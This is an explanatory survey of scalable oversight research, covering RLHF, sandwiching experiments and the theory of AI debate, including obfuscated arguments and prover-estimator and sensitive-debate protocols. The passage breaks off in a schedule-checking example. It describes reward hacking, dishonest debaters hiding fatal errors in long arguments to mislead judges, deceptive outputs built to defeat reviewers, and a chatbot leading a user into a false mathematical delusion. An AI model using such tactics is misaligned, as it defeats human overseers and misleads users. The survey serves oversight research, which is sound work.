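# Whether people can judge the correctness of AI outputs beyond their own competence

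## What it means to judge an answer one could not have produced

AI systems now write proofs, programs and medical advice for people who could not have written them and often cannot check them directly. Research on how such people might still tell correct outputs from incorrect ones is called *scalable oversight*, meaning methods that would let a person supervise a more capable AI system. Google DeepMind calls it amplified oversight. The *judge* in this literature is whoever decides whether an output is correct. This is usually a person, though in many experiments a weaker AI model stands in for one.

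In the spring of 2026 Liam Price, a 23-year-old with no advanced training in mathematics, got a correct proof of a 60-year-old conjecture from ChatGPT. World-class mathematicians had tried the problem and failed, according to Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*. heise online's *Creative solution* reports that Price used a single prompt and did not know which problem the answer solved. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University, who had been working on the conjecture for seven years, learned of the solution from an unexpected email, according to BBC Mundo's *El matemático que llevaba 7 años trabajando en descifrar un enigma*.

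A year earlier Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter living near Toronto, had also received new mathematics from ChatGPT. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens* reports that the conversations took 300 hours over 21 days, and that by the end Brooks believed in a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam. The theory was false, and Brooks later sued OpenAI, as Milton (2026) reports in *Man vs. Machine*. Price and Brooks each had a text that looked like mathematics, and neither had the training to test it, though a mathematician could see the difference between the two texts.

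### Four obstacles

A person may be unable to judge an output because it is too long, as well as because they lack training. A programmer may understand every page of a program but not have the weeks needed to read them all. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, expect volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before AI systems produce work that experts cannot follow. They cite reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that AI writes 75% or more of the companies' new code, and they quote an OpenAI researcher who recalls that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

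An output can also be short but too specialised for the judge. Someone who reads no French cannot judge a one-line translation into French, though someone fluent in both languages could do so at a glance. Or the judge may lack information that skill cannot replace. Jan Leike's *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), an essay defending OpenAI's research strategy, gives the example of nutritional supplements: a buyer without laboratory equipment cannot find out what the pills contain, so the market often fills with poor products.

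An answer is hardest to judge when it depends on a concept the judge lacks. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) thinks that AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognise as good. This does little harm in Go, because the final score shows who won. A plan for a company or a new theory in physics has no such score, and a judge who lacks the ideas behind it may not even know which questions to ask.

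The four obstacles often occur together, but they need different kinds of help. Splitting a long program among fifty readers, which researchers call *decomposition*, deals with its length but doesn't help when judging the program requires a concept that none of them has.

### Why training depends on the judge

A judge's mistakes can affect more than the answer being judged, because developers train models on people's judgments. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, raters say which of several outputs for the same request they prefer. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, to these preferences. The reward model gives each output a number r, and developers adjust it until 1/(1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))) is close to the probability that a rater prefers output A to output B. They then train the original model, by trial and error, to produce outputs with a high r.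 InstructGPT, OpenAI's early use of the method on a large language model, needed about 50,000 comparisons. Leike reports that it raised raters' preference scores as much as a more than hundredfold increase in model size.

That formula does not include correctness. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) describes the goal as an agent that behaves "in accordance with the user's intentions", but the reward model learns what raters prefer. Random errors by raters largely average out. But if raters consistently prefer some kind of persuasive wrong answer, training pushes the model towards such answers, and experiments with real raters have since produced this effect. Raising the score without doing the task better is known as *reward hacking*. In a mild early case, Cotra notes, a model trained too hard against a reward model for summaries began to write repetitive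 and offensive ones. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) drew the general problem as a graph with two lines. The difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can do rises with progress in AI, while the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays flat. Leike expected RLHF to start failing about where the lines cross.

### Is checking easier than producing?

Judging an answer may take much less ability than finding it, so people may be able to judge answers they could not have produced. Solving a Sudoku means trying many candidates against the rules, but anyone can verify a filled-in grid by looking for repeated digits. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* points out that a team of engineers may need years to write the code for a website like Instagram, but an ordinary user can quickly see whether it works.

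Computer science has a precise version of the idea that checking an answer can be easier than producing it. The class P contains the problems a computer can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. The class NP contains those whose proposed solutions a computer can check that fast. If the two classes differ, then checking is easier than solving, in a strict mathematical sense, for a large family of problems. Leike wrote in 2022 that most computer scientists believe they do differ.

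Leike argues that the principle holds far outside mathematics. Spectators who could never play professional football can tell who is winning, buyers compare smartphones they could not build, and employers assess work in a fraction of the time it took to do. His quantitative example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Writing a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours and reviewing one takes about 12, yet separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. That figure is weaker support than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them, and committees can agree and both be wrong. Leike grants that the evidence concerns getting a paper into NeurIPS, which may not be the same as advancing knowledge.

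A variant of the argument in Leike's 2023 talk is more important for AI oversight. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a second AI system points to a line and gives an input on which it fails, a person can check the claim quite easily. The AI does the searching, and the person only has to verify one criticism at a time.

Leike also lists exceptions. Signing one's own name is easier than telling whether a signature is genuine, and encrypting a picture of a dog is easier than recognising that an encrypted file contains one. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2016 talk published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a story-writing system that plagiarises. Copying a passage takes one source, but detecting the copy may take a search through thousands. In all these cases, the producer has something to hide. Leike accepts that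 outputs built to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than honest ones. If a reviewer won't run a program for fear that it contains a trap, rewriting it from scratch could be less work than finding the trap.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks that cases where checking is hard are closer to the rule than the exception. His *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) replies to Paul Christiano, one of the originators of RLHF, who thinks checking is generally easy. Wentworth considers household objects such as a keyboard, a water bottle and a refrigerator, and predicts that close research into almost any of them would reveal faults that make life worse and that would have been worth paying to avoid. Buyers miss these faults because they don't know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix what buyers miss. On this view, people who delegate research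 to an AI system will get work with the same kind of hidden faults.

An earlier essay, Wentworth's *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023), uses a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some of them in green ink. The client cannot tell that the request is incoherent, and could not tell a competent expert from one who only sounds competent. A client who does not notice that the work has failed also has no reason to try again, so trial and error does not help. Wentworth concludes that in RLHF, a rater who cannot distinguish expert writing from an imitation cannot reliably reward the expert writing.

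The analogy with P and NP is also limited, because NP by definition contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture therefore compares solving with checking only where checking is easy. For other problems, checking an answer can be harder than producing one. Anybody can write a program that eventually stops, but no general method exists for deciding whether an arbitrary program will. Many practical questions also have no exact test. A comment on Wentworth's 2024 essay describes a hypothetical AI system that offers a mathematical proof that a certain refrigerator is the best one for the buyer. The buyer could not tell whether the proof starts from correct assumptions about what the buyer values.

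Several readers objected that this sets the bar too high. A shopper needs a refrigerator that improves life at a reasonable price, and it hardly matters whether a better one exists. Another commenter in the same discussion divides hard-to-verify outputs into two groups. When reviewers are unsure about an output, they can reject it or ask for an explanation, which is fairly safe. The dangerous outputs are those that reviewers misread but feel sure about. The commenter believes that good reviewers seldom make this error. Experimenters measure it as *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI system's verdict when it is wrong.

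Leike assumes a judge who knows what a correct answer would have to achieve and would recognise a flaw once somebody pointed it out. Wentworth assumes that nobody points it out, or that the judge could not tell a sound objection from an empty one. AI critics make Wentworth's assumption less secure because they can tell the judge where to look, but the judge may still be unable to follow the dispute. Joshua Clymer (2025) illustrates this worry in *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* with a dispute between human experts. In 2021, many informed onlookers heard Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue at length about how suddenly AI would advance, and could not tell who was right. Wentworth thinks the disagreement over checking could be tested, but that doing so would take a lot of resources.

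### From too little time to too little knowledge

When the term scalable oversight came into use, it described the problem of evaluators who were competent but short of time. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that cleans an office. The owner could say exactly how good the result was after a few hours of inspection. Nobody can spend those hours on every training run, so the robot learns from signals that are quick to check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and a robot trained on visible dirt may sweep the mess under the rug. The paper proposes letting the system see its true reward only occasionally, in 10% of episodes in the simplest suggested experiment, and learn which of the quick signals predict it.

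By 2018 researchers were also working on cases where the judge would not be competent even with ample time. Two proposals from that year recur throughout the later literature, though neither came with an obvious way to test whether it worked. One is debate between AI systems. The other is *amplification*, in which a person answers a hard question with AI helpers that handle its subquestions, and a model then learns to imitate the result. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises this as supervising harder tasks by combining supervision of easy subtasks.

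GPT-3, OpenAI's language model in 2021, contained so much information about illness that it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to write like one of them. People with less medical knowledge than the model contained needed a way to get its best advice and to tell whether they had succeeded. That year, Cotra suggested practising on this kind of problem where the answer is available. Researchers would choose a model whose ability lies between that of two groups of people, have the less able group supervise it with whatever aids the researchers can devise, and check whether the outcome matches what the more able group would have produced. For instance, people who cannot code might supervise a coding model, with software engineers supplying the standard of comparison. The method is called *sandwiching* because the model sits between the two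 groups.

In an early experiment of this kind, reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), Bowman and colleagues found that people chatting with an unreliable assistant did better than either the people or the assistant alone. They define scalable oversight as supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors on most of the relevant skills, whereas the busy office owner's problem was a lack of time. That older problem remains. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) still lists the burden of frequent human evaluation beside the complexity of what people have to evaluate, and the code that Bodkin and colleagues worry about is mostly code that an engineer could understand. Bodkin and colleagues also know of no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

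### The measuring problem

To score a judge, an experimenter needs the *ground truth*, the correct answer that the judge does not have. Leike wrote in 2023 that a good test task should come from the real world and be too hard for people to evaluate unaided, and that somebody should know the right answer. The first two requirements tend to rule out the third, and when nobody can evaluate the output, the experimenter cannot tell whether the judge evaluated it well.

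Every experiment therefore replaces the real case with one in which the judge is at a disadvantage and the experimenter is not.

| Stand-in | What the judge lacks | Where the ground truth comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden text: the AI systems can read a passage and the judge cannot | Information | The passage |
| Non-experts: people judge answers in a field they have not studied | Specialised knowledge | Experts, or an answer key |
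| Weaker models: a small model judges a more capable one | General ability | An answer key |
| Planted flaws: someone damages a good answer and the judge must notice | The location of the flaw | The person or system that planted it |

Leike favoured planting flaws in answers because the method works on real requests. An experimenter takes an answer ChatGPT gave a real user, has a person or an AI system introduce a subtle error, and shows each evaluator at random either the original or the flawed version. Comparing evaluators with and without AI assistance then shows how much the assistance helps. An audience member pointed out that evaluators, or their AI assistants, might learn to detect traces of the tampering instead of the error, and Leike agreed that this was an open question. He also noted that sandwiching works only where there are experts to trust.

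The stand-ins differ in how closely they resemble the case that matters. A judge who cannot see a passage would understand it if allowed to read it, so hiding text simulates missing information and provides little evidence about missing concepts. Non-experts come closer, although they could often close the gap with some months of study. Weaker models are cheap, and experimenters can make the gap between judge and judged as wide as they want, but the models may not make the same mistakes as people. No stand-in with a human answer key exists for a concept that no human has, so results about that case are extrapolations.

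Most of the experiments compare a few protocols. In *consultancy*, an AI system argues to the judge for an answer assigned by the experimenter, which is wrong half the time. A judge who always believes the consultant scores 50% on two-choice questions, the same as chance, so a higher score reflects some ability to see through false arguments. In *open consultancy*, the AI system argues for whichever answer it prefers. This is closer to ordinary use, but a high score may not reflect the judge's ability. If the system prefers the right answer 90% of the time, a judge who always believes it also scores 90%.

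In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers, or one attacks the other's answer, and the judge picks the winner. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) explains that a supervisor who cannot assess an answer may still be able to see whether its author defended it successfully. A member of Leike's audience, who could not understand what physicists said about quantum gravity, already did something similar by getting two of them to argue with each other. Like the AI system that points to a bug, debate relies on an objection being easier to check than to find. It also relies on the honest side having a good enough objection and on the judge not being swayed by a bad one.

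## Mathematical theory: what a limited but error-free judge can verify

The proposal to let AI systems debate included a mathematical argument that a weak judge could supervise much stronger debaters. The argument comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, and builds on the theory of interactive proofs.

### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind person holds two balls that look identical to them, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person can test this claim without seeing the colours. They hide the balls behind their back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask the friend whether they were swapped. If the colours differ, the friend will always answer correctly. If they are the same, the friend has to guess, and the chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is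 about one in a million.

*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes the general form of an interactive proof. A powerful but untrusted *prover* exchanges messages with a weak *verifier* about some statement, and the exchange must meet two conditions. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can get the verifier to accept a true statement. *Soundness* means that no prover can get the verifier to accept a false statement, except with a small probability.

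Adi Shamir proved that interactive proofs cover every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size. Some of these computations may take exponentially long, but the verifier needs only polynomial time.

Shamir's method requires an exact mathematical definition of the computation, and human judgment has no such definition. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of an AI system that drafts a long contract, where whether a clause is correct depends on how people would read it. The theory represents their readings by an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how. Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult such a black box. Adding a second prover who competes with the first restores the ability to verify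 them, which is why theoretical work on AI oversight has mostly studied debate.

### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, define the game in five steps:

1. Both AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks the winner.
5. One side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system towards whatever wins.

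The two systems may give the same answer, and neither has to defend a falsehood. After training, users can take the answer from step 2 without a debate. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

In an everyday example, two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue before a judge about where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of objections, not every argument for or against each place, and a debater who abandons that line, for example by suddenly proposing Hawaii, loses. In this way a short debate can stand in for an enormous tree of possible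 arguments, just as one game between two strong Go players is evidence about which opening move was better.

Debate favors the honest side more when debaters must commit to an answer in advance. In a small experiment, Irving and colleagues had two programs debate which digit an image showed. Between them, the programs revealed six pixels to an image classifier, which served as the judge. The classifier named the right digit 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random. In debates where the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. When the liar could win with any wrong digit, the honest side won 74.4% of the time.

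### Adding up 1,024 numbers

The game can save a judge work. For example, Alice claims that a list of 1,024 numbers adds up to 50,007, when the true total is 50,000. The judge could check her claim by doing 1,023 additions, but has time for only a few.

Alice must first state the sum of each half of the list. The judge checks with one addition that the two sums add up to 50,007. Since that total is false, at least one of the sums must be false too. Suppose Alice gives 24,600 for the first half, which is correct, and 25,407 for the second, which is 7 too high. Bob disputes the second half. Alice now has to split 25,407 between two quarters, and again at least one of the figures must be false. The disputed stretch shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then 256, and after ten halvings it is a single entry. Alice claims this entry is 58, but the judge looks it up and finds 51, so Bob wins.

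The judge has done ten additions and looked up one number. A list of a million numbers would take only twenty halvings. If Alice had stated the correct total, she could have given correct sums at every halving, and whichever entry Bob's choices led to would have matched. Alice's best strategy is therefore to state the correct total. Irving and colleagues use the same procedure to count the primes below an astronomically large number, and the judge finishes by testing one number for primality.

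Bob has to know at every stage which half is wrong. This is easy with a list of numbers, since Bob can add them up. If Bob had to guess, and Alice hid the error in one half each time, he would reach the false entry in only one debate out of 1,024.

### The PSPACE theorem

Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer. The theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge follows its procedure without error.

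The proof starts with short exchanges and adds turns. The judge alone can solve problems in P, and can also solve those in NP if one AI system proposes solutions. If a second system can then object, the judge can settle questions of the form "is there a statement x that no reply y defeats?", and each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". When the number of turns can grow with the size of the question, the judge can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE. These include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps, as long as a description of its state at any moment stays reasonably short.

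Irving and colleagues call these results analogies and do not expect real AI systems to solve all of PSPACE. The results give them hope that human supervision need not limit a well-trained system.

### Obfuscated arguments

Two years later, in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported a problem that arose when people debated physics questions under rules based on the game. A dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong.

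They illustrate such *obfuscated arguments* with RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Fast tests show it is not prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater can argue that it is prime by making two claims: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. At least one claim must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without information about the factors. A debater who could always tell could factor the number. Splitting the ranges further doesn't help, because the same difficulty recurs at each level.

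A judge might learn to distrust this particular argument, because it looks nothing like the opposing side's short proof. The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Barnes and Christiano could construct obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they studied, including one about icebergs and one about a ball on a string. Their method starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer, then defends both statements in the same way. After many rounds, each step is very likely to be true.

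The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. Every step the judge checks is right in the correct argument, and almost every step is right in the flawed one.

Checking steps at random doesn't distinguish the two cases. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who reads 100 different steps has a 10% chance of finding the flaw. For a 95% chance, the judge must read 950, so the debate saves the judge almost no work. Random checks do work when an argument can fail only if many of its steps are wrong. If 100 of the 1,000 steps would have to be false, 30 random checks find a false one about 96% of the time. Barnes and Christiano therefore conclude that a judge can trust an argument only when it is short enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors.

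If the debaters have unlimited computing power, debate reaches PSPACE, or the still larger class NEXP with an extra rule that Barnes and Christiano had added. They argue that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time work, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class, MA, which is roughly the problems with proofs short enough for a randomized polynomial-time checker to go through. An expert can often be justified in being 90% confident without being able to write out, in any reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could follow step by step. They think the problem also affects amplification, which works through subquestions too.

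### Doubly-efficient debate: write everything down

The PSPACE theorem assumes that both sides have unlimited computing power. In the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues required the honest side to win with modest computing power even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. They call a debate *doubly efficient* if the honest debaters need only polynomial time and the verifier needs much less.

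Their protocol for this uses *cross-examination*, in which a debater can question separate copies of the opponent. The copies cannot communicate, so a liar has trouble keeping a story consistent. Alice writes out every step of the computation, Bob points to a step he says is wrong, and the verifier checks only that step.

The theorem covers any problem that a computation can decide in T steps while consulting human judgment on questions of length l. For any such problem, there is a debate with cross-examination that the honest debater can win against any opponent using O(T log T) steps, meaning at most a fixed multiple of T log T. The verifier uses O(l log T) steps and a constant number of human judgments. Without cross-examination, the number of human judgments is still constant, but the verifier needs O(S log T) steps, where S is the memory that the computation uses. A related theorem covers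 tasks where the AI system must first come up with a solution, such as a plan. If a T-step procedure with access to human judgment could check the solution, debaters who have the solution can settle whether it is correct with a constant number of human judgments.

People do not always give the same answer to the same question, so another version treats each answer as random. It assumes the computation is *K-Lipschitz*, which means if the probability of each human answer shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final result shifts by less than K times that amount. The debate then needs on the order of K² human judgments, and the right side wins with probability at least 3/5, though repeating the debate can raise this. For example, suppose an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one for a clear methodological flaw. Alice estimates that three quarters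 of people would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the question goes to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters. The researchers also verified a version of this theorem in Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof.

Obfuscation is not a threat here, because Bob can check all T steps himself. But the theorems apply only where a person with enough patience could have verified the whole written argument. For a large program, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of the code works. Doubly-efficient debate therefore lacks an advantage of the halving game, in which the debaters could argue about a few sums without writing out all the others.

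### Prover-estimator debate: say how likely each step is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) returns to splitting claims into subclaims but no longer requires Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into q subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for the possible answers to each one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim for d rounds, and human judgment decides the last one. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she earns points in proportion to its size.

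Suppose one of the q subclaims is false and neither side can tell which. Bob gives each subclaim a 1/q probability of being false. Whichever one Alice chooses is almost certainly true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 1/q and Alice gains very little. If Alice obfuscates again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1/q². Bob wins by expressing the right amount of uncertainty, whereas in the older game he had to identify the false subclaim.

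The same tactic could defeat an honest Alice, since Bob can cast slight doubt on every step of a correct argument. The protocol therefore works only for arguments that tolerate slight doubt. An argument is *ρ-stable* at a given step if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ times ε. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find it effective, and the claim is that most of them do. Overturning that majority would take wrong answers about a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ = 4 however many studies there are. A chain of 1,000 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 1,000.

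The main theorem concerns questions for which a polynomial-time procedure, with access to human judgment, can check a proof of either a yes or a no. The question must split into q subquestions at each of d levels. The theorem has two halves:

- *Completeness.* Suppose that, on all but a fraction γ of the questions (with γ below one half), an available strategy for Alice answers the question and all its subquestions correctly. Suppose also that the decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ. Then some strategy earns Alice an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), against any Bob, on at least 1 − 2γ of the questions.
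- *Soundness.* For every strategy of Alice's and every margin η above zero, there is a Bob who holds Alice's average payoff to at most p/ρ^(d+1) + η, where p is the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. For questions of length n, this Bob needs a circuit of size O(q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η²) that can consult Alice's strategy at each gate.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, an honest Alice can expect at least 1/256 on nearly every question, while an Alice who is right half the time can get no more than about 1/512 on average. Training can in principle detect that difference. But the work Bob must do grows very fast with q. The factor 2^(3q) is about a billion for ten subclaims, so the theorem is useful only when Alice splits claims into a few parts at a time.

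A second theorem describes where training should end up if Alice settles on a strategy and Bob then responds as well as he can, which is called a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the conditions on Alice's knowledge and on stability each fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every such equilibrium. This also holds for approximate equilibria in which neither side could gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1) by changing strategy.

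The protocol requires stability only for completeness. If the only arguments Alice can find for a true claim are unstable, the protocol rejects them because it has no way to distinguish them from false ones. Many mathematical proofs are unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might send mathematical subclaims to a proof checker such as Lean and use debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

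The first version of the 2025 paper contained an error in its main theorem. That version defined stability using the conditional probabilities of subclaims, whereas the corrected version of July 2026 uses the probability of each subclaim taken separately. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined the paper as authors. When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol on a research forum in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes replied that formalising the problem was a big accomplishment, but she did not think the result should change many minds about whether obfuscated arguments threaten oversight methods that split questions into parts.

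### How little of a debate the judge must read

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, February 2026) again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. It defines the *debate query complexity* of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits that a judge must inspect, in the input and the debate together, to be sure of the right answer. This measure doesn't include the length of the debate.

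The debate query complexity of a function is the number of bits of a debate that a verifier must read to decide the function's value. The functions for which this number is O(log n), where n is the length of the input in bits, have been proved to be exactly those in PSPACE/poly. These are the functions a computer can calculate with a polynomial amount of memory and a polynomially long piece of advice that depends only on n. So if a debate of polynomial length with a polynomial-time verifier can settle a question, some debate can settle it with the verifier reading only a logarithmic number of bits.

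If a circuit of s logic gates computes the function, Alice again writes everything down by stating the value of every gate, and Bob names one that he says is wrong. The verifier reads log s bits (with logarithms to base 2) to learn which gate Bob means, and three more for the gate's value and its two inputs. The debate query complexity is therefore at most log s + 3. For a function that depends on all n bits of its input, it is at least log n. Letting the verifier choose at random what to read lowers this by at most three bits, if it may err no more than a third of the time.

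Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. That figure, the logarithm of a million, corresponds to their lower bound, and harder problems can require more. For a circuit of a trillion gates, their method takes 43 queries, which is still very little for a judge to read. The harder task is Bob's, because he must find the faulty gate among a trillion. The theorem assumes all-powerful debaters, who can do this, so it doesn't solve the obfuscation problem.

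### The instance-optimal protocol and its limit

By the summer of 2026 some researchers were asking whether a second debater was necessary. Chen and colleagues object that debate needs two equally able systems, one of them truthful, with proper incentives to oppose each other. They give single-prover proofs for computations that are *robust*, meaning the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. In one version the verifier consults the oracle only O(1/ε) times, but this is secure only against provers limited to polynomial time. Another version needs a single query but requires an oracle with a special algebraic structure. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that no single-prover method can cover every computation that consults an oracle. If the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier has to check every answer.

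In October 2026, Li and Xun, two of the three who had corrected the prover-estimator theorem, joined Chen and Brown-Cohen to publish a simpler form of debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and states an answer to each. Bob either shows that the argument is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case Alice loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. He uses a standard optimisation method to set the probability of picking each one.

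Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 papers, a majority, support a certain statistical assumption. If the majority claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is lying about at least 17 of the 66. Bob then has a more than one-in-four chance of finding a lie when he checks one of the 66 at random, and ten such checks catch Alice about 95% of the time. If Alice had claimed only 50 supporting papers, a single lie could decide the majority and Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol makes Alice lose if she relies on such a narrow margin.

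The measure of sensitivity is *fractional block sensitivity*, which comes from an older branch of complexity theory and is equivalent to ρ-stability. Li and colleagues proved that an honest Alice always wins if she can split the question into a tree of subquestions, answer all of them correctly, and keep the sensitivity at or below ρ at every split. They also proved that if her answer to the original question is wrong, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, whatever her strategy, where d is the number of levels. With ρ = 4 and three levels, she loses at least one debate in 64 on average, so about 190 repetitions catch a wrong answer 95% of the time. If each claim splits into 99 subclaims, the full three-level tree has 970,299 endpoints.

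This guarantee holds for each question, whereas the prover-estimator guarantee holds on average over many questions. Honest play is also each side's best strategy whatever the other does, which should make training easier than it would be for a Stackelberg equilibrium.

A final theorem sets a minimum number of questions for any protocol of this kind. It assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different, that the sensitivity is at least ρ at every split, and that the checkers can learn about human judgment only by asking. Bob and the judge together must then ask at least (1 − 2ε)·ρ^d questions to be right with probability 1 − ε. For a single chain of 1,000 steps that must all hold, 95% reliability takes at least 900 questions. This is consistent with doubly-efficient debate, where Bob checks everything and people check almost nothing, because the count includes Bob's questions.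 For a fixed reliability, the new protocol matches the minimum up to a constant factor on every instance, so Li and colleagues call it instance-optimal. They argue that a protocol could do better only by looking inside the black box of human judgment, and they find it implausible that anyone could read the code that implements it.

### Correct by definition

All these theorems treat the judge's answer to the last small question as correct. In the sum, the judge reads the final entry correctly, and in the February 2026 result, the verifier never misreads a gate. In the protocols that use an oracle, the oracle's answers are correct by definition. Even the version with random answers takes the spread of human opinion as the standard, so Alice has to predict how many people would see a flaw in the caffeine study, whether or not it has one. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' contract example, correctness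 is "defined by human judgement", so a clause that a court would later strike down is correct in the model if the people who serve as the oracle would all approve it. In 2023 they listed an oracle that answers some questions incorrectly as an open problem, and later work has begun to study judges who make mistakes.

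## Mathematical theory: what changes when the judge makes mistakes

The simplest model of a fallible judge in debate assumes some probability that the judge picks the right side. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses this model and finds that a debate reaches the right answer with about that probability. A judge who can barely tell the better argument from the worse one is right about half the time. The model doesn't explain what determines a judge's accuracy, so other work studies the individual checks that make up a verdict.

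### Checking a claim one detail at a time

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an AI system about details of its claim and sometimes makes mistakes when checking the answers. In the main example, the AI system has drawn up a conference schedule and claims it has no conflicts. The organiser first lists every requirement the schedule must meet, then picks one at random and asks for the relevant entries. If Lee gives a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and joins a panel at 10:15, comparing the two entries with the records exposes the conflict, whatever the AI system replies.

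The organiser can accept a false claim or reject a true one, and the model sets a target for each. The chance of accepting a false claim should be at most δ, and the chance of rejecting a true one at most γ. Three numbers describe a check:

- q is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes the check when the person performs it correctly.
- c is a lower limit on the chance that the person performs it correctly.
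- a is a lower limit on the chance that an honest AI system gives a truthful answer with enough detail to check.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. It then fails a check only if the person performs the check correctly and the check exposes the fault, so it passes with probability at most q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q). The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it by 1/q̄ after each passed check. The organiser accepts the claim once the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a 5% target, and rejects it if a check fails or time runs out first.

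By Theorem 1, this rule accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its answers to everything the organiser has asked. When the claim is false, the score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and plays only fair or unfavourable games. This gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars.

By Theorem 2, if K passed checks are enough to reach the threshold, an honest AI system gets a true claim accepted with probability at least the product of a × c over those K checks. Each extra check therefore makes it harder for a false claim to get through, but also gives a true claim another chance to fail. The shortest acceptable review depends on δ and the longest on γ. Sometimes no length meets both targets.

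### A schedule with ten requirements

Suppose the list has ten requirements and the schedule violates one. A random check misses the violation 90% of the time, so q = 0.9. If the organiser never makes mistakes, the false claim passes n checks with probability 0.9ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 29 checks.

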